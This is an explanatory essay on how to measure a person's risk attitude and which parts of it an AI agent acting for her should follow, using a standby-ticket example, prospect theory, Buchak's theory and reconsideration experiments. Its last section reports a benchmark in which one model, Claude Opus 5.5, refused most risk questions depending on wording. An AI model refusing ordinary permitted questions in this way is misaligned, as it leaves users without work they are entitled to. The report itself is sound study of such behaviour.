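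The link with real behaviour is even weaker. In Frey and colleagues' study, behavioural tasks had an average correlation of 0.03 with real risky activities, so a typical task explained about 0.1% of the differences between people. The correlation for stated willingness to take risks was higher but still low, at 0.13.

These figures are a poor guide to whether lottery questions about money predict financial decisions. The real activities were mostly ones such as smoking, drinking and drug use, which also depend on addiction and opportunity. A fairer test would compare a person's answers about investment lotteries with her actual investments. Bagaïni and colleagues note that there are few studies of how well risk measures predict real outcomes, and suggest using objective records such as stock portfolios and hospital visits.

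People give more stable answers when asked how willing they are to take risks than when asked to choose between lotteries, but a score of 7 out of 10 isn't enough for a program to decide whether to buy a ticket with a 75% chance of a seat. The score could serve as a starting estimate, which the program then corrects with lottery questions about the decisions it will make.

### Described and experienced odds

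Most lottery questions give the odds, while a driver or an investor usually learns them from past outcomes. Psychologists have found that this difference can change what people choose. To compare the two cases, Ge and colleagues used three pairs of options, each presented once as gains and once as losses. One pair was an 80% chance of 5,000 and a sure 3,500. Participants read either the odds or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option.

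Ge and colleagues fitted prospect theory to everyone's answers together. The table gives the estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Parameter | Stated odds | Past payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the value function | 0.04 (0.01 to 3.81) | 1.03 (0.74 to 1.24) |
| Loss aversion | 66 (0.01 to 1,000) | 0.89 (0.21 to 2.81) |
| Probability weighting | 0.13 (0.03 to 1.96) | 0.83 (0.71 to 1.44) |
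| Consistency of choice (β) | 0.49 (0.02 to 194) | 9 (3.3 to 16) |

The estimates suggest that people were extremely cautious when they read the odds and almost risk neutral when they read past payoffs, but the intervals for stated odds are so wide that they include every estimate from past payoffs. Six questions are too few to estimate four parameters well. The weighting estimate of 0.13 can't be taken literally, because in the usual formula it gives a 10% chance and an 80% chance the same weight of about 1%. Ge and colleagues also advise against treating the parameters as precise.

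The choices themselves are better evidence than the parameters. They were closer to maximising expected value when people saw past payoffs, so the presentation made a difference. Some of the difference may come from the lists, since an outcome with a 10% chance is missing from 12% of lists of 20 payoffs. Reading a list also differs from experiencing the outcomes one at a time, which is how people learned the odds in much of the earlier research. An analyst who wants to predict a driver's behaviour should let her learn the odds by driving, and compare the model's predictions with the frequencies she saw.

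### Complicated options without risk

A person may also value a lottery oddly because it is hard to work out what it is worth. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this by describing each lottery as 100 boxes of money. If 90 boxes each contain 25 dollars and the rest are empty, opening one at random gives a 90% chance of 25 dollars. Oprea also offered a riskless version, called a mirror, that paid the average of all 100 boxes. In this example the mirror pays 22.50 dollars for certain, so anyone who values it at less has made a mistake.

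The 184 people in the main experiment valued lotteries in the way prospect theory predicts. They overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, and did the reverse for losses. The same pattern appeared with mirrors and was 97% as strong. Apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries. People who departed further from expected value on lotteries also tended to do so on mirrors, with a correlation of 0.68. If the pattern came entirely from attitudes to risk, people would show it for lotteries but not for mirrors, and only 14% did. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a risk attitude is really a mistake caused by complexity.

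Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* that Oprea's experiment confused people. Three quarters of the participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median person valued mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries in line with prospect theory. According to the blog Data Colada's account of the critique, 21% of Oprea's participants valued a clearly better option below a worse one, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

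Careless answers can look like probability weighting. A 10% chance of $25 has an expected value of $2.50, so someone who picks a random number between 0 and 25 will usually overvalue it, and will usually undervalue a 90% chance of $25. Because the same person would misvalue mirrors in the same way, carelessness could also explain part of the correlation between answers for lotteries and answers for mirrors.

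Oprea (2025) shows in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the pattern for mirrors remains among people who made no comprehension mistakes if we look at the mean instead of the median. He adds that the comprehension questions were there to train people, and that their errors fell sharply as they went along. But the mean doesn't settle the matter, because there is far more room above 2.50 than below it on a scale from 0 to 25, so a few careless people can raise the mean a lot. In later experiments with simple choices between two options, Ferdinand Vieider found nearly identical choices for lotteries and mirrors, while George Wu found large differences.

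Mirrors are a useful check on an individual, whoever is right. A user might value a 90% chance of 25 dollars at 17 dollars. If she also values a certain payment of 90% of 25 dollars at 17 dollars, her valuation of the lottery is no evidence that she dislikes risk. It is much better evidence if she values the certain payment at its full 22.50 dollars.

### How a wrong model of behaviour distorts the reward

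A learner that infers reward from behaviour will misjudge what people want if it is wrong about how they choose. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have rewards of 100, 50 and 0, and a risk-averse person finds B exactly as good as a 75% chance of A, otherwise C. A learner that assumes she is risk neutral will give B a reward of 75. If rewards add up, it will value two Bs at 150 and prefer them to one A, even though she values both options at 100. The error about risk therefore leads to a mistaken preference between options that involve no risk. More data of the same kind won't correct the error, as Tung and colleagues' simulations also showed.

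No simple model of human behaviour is exactly right, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward, and work out which errors each standard model can tolerate. Under the Boltzmann rule, the answer depends on which choices the model gets wrong. With β = 1, an error of one percentage point in the probability of a nearly even choice changes the inferred reward gap by only 0.04. The inferred gap for a very bad outcome is much more sensitive to error, and choice frequencies measure it poorly anyway. If a person presses the wrong button once in a thousand times, a learner that doesn't allow for such slips will infer that a disaster is only about 7 units worse than the alternative, even if the true gap is 50.

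Making the model of behaviour more realistic helps. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. Learning the model of behaviour from the same data as the reward is much harder. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a learner which looks for the simplest combined explanation of the two can always end up with a useless explanation. For example, it could conclude that a person never makes mistakes and that everything she does is exactly what she wants.

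### Judging a claim to have learned someone's risk attitude

A developer who only wants to predict more answers to the same kind of lottery question can stop after testing unseen lotteries. If a system will make decisions for the person, these questions are also worth asking:

- Does the model predict her unseen choices better than expected value does, and how close does it come to her own consistency?
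- Did anyone repeat the questions later, and were the estimates similar?
- How do the largest stakes in the data compare with the largest the system will handle?
- Did the questions involve the same kinds of outcome as the system's decisions, and did she learn the odds in the same way?
- Does she value riskless versions of the lotteries correctly?
- How wide are the intervals around the estimates, and do they allow for different assumptions about her mistakes and beliefs?
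- Has anyone compared the predictions with decisions she has really made?

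## Deciding which parts of a learned risk attitude a system should follow

The traveller wants at least an 85% chance of a seat before she gives up flight B, so an accurate model of her will predict that she refuses a 75% standby ticket. A program acting on her behalf should not necessarily refuse it, because she might consider some of her caution a mistake. Decision theorists disagree about which parts of her caution the program should keep.

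### Removing probability weighting and loss aversion

Analysts traditionally use expected utility both to interpret people's answers and to advise them. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, keep expected utility for advice but interpret the answers with prospect theory. They work out which utilities would lead someone who distorts probabilities and gives losses more weight than gains to give those answers, and then recommend the option with the highest expected utility.

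As before, the direct flight A has a utility of 1 and tomorrow's flight C has a utility of 0. When the traveller names a probability, she probably takes flight B as her reference point, so that A counts as a gain and C as a loss. At the probability p that makes her indifferent, the two balance:

w⁺(p) × (1 − u(B)) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u(B)

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. Rearranging gives the corrected utility:

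u(B) = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p))

With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, an 85% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.65, a 15% chance of a loss has a weight of 0.22, and the loss-aversion coefficient λ is 2.25. The utility of B is then 0.57 instead of 0.85. The 75% ticket has an expected utility of 0.75, which is higher, so the program should buy it.

The main evidence for such corrections is that they make different ways of measuring utility agree. In the 2001 experiment, the correction removed the gap between probability equivalents and certainty equivalents. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, compared standard gambles about health with questions about how many years of life people would give up to be healthy. After they corrected for weighting, loss aversion and the curvature of utility, all measured in the same study, the two methods no longer gave significantly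 different results. This agreement shows that prospect theory describes the answers well, but not that people would reject what the correction removes.

The traveller's corrected utility also depends heavily on λ. If she weighs losses and gains equally, B has a utility of 0.75 and buying the ticket is about as good as not buying it. So the advice to buy it rests on the assumption that she is about as loss averse as the median student. Measuring her own loss aversion would be better, but such estimates agreed poorly between tasks in Pedroni and colleagues' study.

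A program can avoid some of this by asking different questions. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) used five methods to measure the utility that 65 economics students assigned to health states. Prospect theory did better than expected utility when one option was certain, but no better when both were risky. The 2001 paper proposes corrected utilities for cases where the analyst can't work through the biases with the person.

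*Merely Means Paternalist* (2023) examines whether corrections like these only help people reach their own goals. If the traveller misjudges what an 85% chance amounts to, correcting her is like correcting her arithmetic. But if she gives being stranded until tomorrow more weight than an average would, the correction replaces her goal with someone else's.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight on purpose

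The philosopher Lara Buchak defends this second possibility in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. Briggs (2015), in a review also titled *Risk and Rationality*, explains that the theory is a rival account of ideal rationality, not a description of how people choose. Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is rational but denies that rationality requires it (Ahmed, *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*).

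Her theory adds a risk function r to utilities and probabilities. With the outcomes ordered from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility of an option is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The sum starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is the least the person can get. It then adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its value.

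For a standby ticket, the formula reduces to r(p). With r(p) = p², the traveller's answer gives B a utility of 0.85², or about 0.72. The 75% ticket has a utility of only about 0.56, so the program refuses it. The program would also refuse it with any other increasing r, because r(0.75) would still be below r(0.85).

For gains, this is the same mathematics as probability weighting in prospect theory. But Buchak's theory has no reference point and therefore no loss aversion. A program could accept her argument and still treat loss aversion as a mistake. With the median parameters, the possible policies are:

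| What the program keeps | Lowest acceptable chance of a seat | The 75% ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in her answer | 85% | Refuse |
| Utility and probability weighting | 76% | Refuse, narrowly |
| Utility only | 57% | Buy |

One objection is that such a person acts against her own estimates. In the example with r(p) = p², the ticket's expected utility of 0.75 is higher than B's 0.72, yet she prefers B. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) presents this mismatch as a reason to distrust any departure from expected utility. The objection is strongest for someone who already agrees that an option is worth its average, which Buchak disputes. In her view, people may reasonably differ over how much a good guaranteed minimum matters compared with the chance of something better.

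Richard Pettigrew also argues that expected utility can represent the same preferences if the outcomes include the risk, much as counting disappointment as part of the outcome can explain Allais's choices. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2020) replies to Pettigrew and Briggs, who both hold that only expected utility maximisers are rational. The program refuses the ticket whether or not the outcomes are redescribed, but redescribing them makes the model harder to reuse, because the utility of tomorrow's flight then depends on what else was on offer.

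It is harder to decide what counts as an outcome. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that Buchak's theory applies only when outcomes include everything the person cares about. At that level of detail, a sure £2,400 is a gamble, since its value depends on how the rest of the person's life goes, and the theory does not easily reproduce the common Allais choices it was meant to justify. Buchak has offered two replies, and Thoma and Weisberg find problems with both. This matters in practice too, because a risk function that treats Flight B as certain leaves out the risk that it will be late.

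Another objection is that people who weight risks can lose money for certain. Suppose a woman values money in proportion to its amount, has r(p) = p², and owns two bets, one paying 100 dollars if a coin lands heads and the other paying 100 if it lands tails. If she judges them separately, each is worth 25 dollars to her, so she would sell each for 30 and give up a sure 100 dollars for 60. She avoids the loss if she judges them together, because selling one would leave her with either 30 or 130 dollars, a gamble worth 55 to her, while keeping both guarantees her 100. Buchak (2017) answers an argument of this type in *Replies to Commentators*.

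Judging choices together can also reverse the decision about the ticket. If the traveller will face the same choice on 100 independent trips, and the utilities of the trips add up, then with r(p) = p² a hundred 75% tickets are worth about 72.6 to her as a bundle, compared with 72.3 for a hundred B flights. She should therefore accept a policy of always buying the ticket, even though she should refuse a single one. A program that uses Buchak's theory needs a rule for how many of its user's choices to evaluate at once.

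### Asking the person to reconsider

Following the traveller's choices as they stand avoids these disputes until her answers conflict. Suppose she also reports that a 50% chance of B is as good as a 34% chance of A, with C otherwise in both cases. If her first answer is right, independence implies 43%, not 34%. Taken alone, the second answer gives B a utility of 0.68, which would make the 75% ticket worth buying. A program that assigns B a single utility has to overrule one of her answers. In *If nudge cannot be applied*, Li, Li and Wakker (2014) argue that decision analysts can't always avoid this kind of paternalism, though they expect the argument to remain controversial.

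The program could instead show her the conflict. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested how people respond to such conflicts. They asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted rules such as independence and transitivity to make choices for them. About 85% chose each rule. The participants then picked between lotteries and saw every case in which their picks broke a rule they had chosen. They could change the picks, drop the rule, or leave both unchanged.

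Across all six rules, people changed their picks to fit the rule in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in 13%. For independence, which matters most for risk attitudes, they changed their picks in 34% of cases, dropped the rule in 16% and left the conflict unresolved in 47%. The 34% may overstate how often people thought their original picks were mistaken. In an online follow-up with 500 people, 31% of violations of independence ended with picks that fitted the rule, but so did 31% of violations of a deliberately absurd rule that reversed independence.

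In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one rule at a time. People favoured the real rule over its reversed version only for transitivity and for the rule that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice. There was no such evidence for independence. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out, so a person who leaves a conflict unresolved hasn't necessarily endorsed it.

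Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the absurd rules, whose presence might have made the sensible ones look better. They found that about 70% of the violations they could classify clearly were intentional, meaning that the person kept the choice and ended up rejecting the rule. Their choice of lotteries probably raised this share, because people might break a rule in them to avoid regret. They tested four rules but not independence itself.

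The best evidence for reconsideration comes from Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They broke independence into six simple steps and asked students about hypothetical retirement investments. Among the 237 students who took part in two sessions, inconsistencies with these steps fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible. Students revised 46% of inconsistent pairs of choices but only 1.9% of consistent ones, so they weren't just changing answers whenever someone asked. The one step that reflection didn't restore concerned what would have happened otherwise, a comparison that can cause regret.

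Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in risk aversion, which is evidence against assuming that a person who thought carefully would accept the large correction from 0.85 to 0.57. This evidence is not decisive, because they used only probabilities of 25% and 50% and assumed expected utility when estimating risk aversion.

The program could show the traveller her two answers side by side and explain why they conflict. If she lowers the 85% to 68%, it should buy the 75% ticket. If she raises the 34% to 43%, it should refuse the ticket. If she understands the conflict and keeps both answers, it can still follow both by refusing the ticket when a sure flight is available and using her other answer when every option is risky. Checking with her takes a few minutes, which is reasonable for a pension or years of bookings but not for one trip.

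### Matching the user and setting limits

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* starts from the intuition that an agent acting for risk-averse people should be risk averse too. The paper treats this as a claim that needs a defence, and says that whether it holds depends partly on the relationship between the agent and its user. If a traveller uses a program to book trips in her place, it has good reason to book what she would have booked, since she is the one who could get stranded. If she hired it for its judgment, as she might hire a financial adviser, she may want it to correct some of her habits.

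The case for matching a user's risk attitude is much weaker when other people bear the risk. An impatient user may accept a 5% chance that her delivery robot bumps into someone, but the pedestrians haven't agreed to it. Her risk attitude is evidence about which risks she will accept for herself, and it doesn't entitle her to impose risks on them.

Developers also see risks that no single user sees. Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring a bystander. One user could go a lifetime without causing an injury, but a million such actions across all users would cause about 100. If all the agents run the same software, one fault could cause many of those injuries at once. The developer therefore has reason to set a limit that no user can relax, and to apply each user's risk attitude only to the options within that limit.

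Having many users, however, doesn't justify treating each of them as risk neutral. If a developer buys 10,000 travellers tickets on unrelated flights, each with a 75% chance of a seat, it can be almost certain that between 74% and 76% of them will get one, so the developer faces hardly any risk. But about 2,500 people will still have to wait until the next day, and they aren't compensated by other travellers getting seats.

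### What current models do by default

Until a program has learned its user's risk attitude, it will tend to act on the attitude of the model it runs on. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, from November 2026, tested nine language models on choices between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger or smaller one. Most of the leading models were close to risk neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated expected value in nearly every scenario, whether it concerned medicine, crops or school policy. Claude Opus 5 was the main exception, showing strong risk aversion in six of thirteen realistic scenarios.

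The researchers left a tenth model, Claude Opus 5.5, out of the main analysis because it refused so many questions. In one scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first, so its refusals seem to be more a reaction to wording than considered caution.

Five of the nine models changed their choices depending on who would benefit, and all five were more cautious for a human than for themselves. Opus 5 valued an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing at 9.1 tokens for itself and 8.0 for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol valued the gamble the same in both cases. A cautious user of that model would have to state her attitude to risk, or rely on a developer who had trained the model to match it.

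Testing a model with small sums can also mislead, because models can become more cautious as the stakes rise. As the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the share of that value that Claude Sonnet 5 would give up for certainty rose from about 10% to 24%, and the share for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from zero to about 8%. A user who liked how a model handled a thousand dollars could find it too cautious with her retirement savings.

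The researchers also warn that a model's choices over a good, like a person's, reflect both its risk attitude and the declining value of each additional unit of that good, and they did not try to separate the two. In one scenario, Opus 5 turned down a fund with a higher expected return on behalf of a teachers' pension scheme. It wrote that a shortfall would hurt retirees, while a surplus would benefit them only modestly. A risk-neutral adviser could make the same argument, because it concerns the value of money to the scheme. The explanation may not be the real cause of the choice, but a developer who read the choice as pure risk aversion and trained the model to be bolder could end up with a model that ignores what the money is for.
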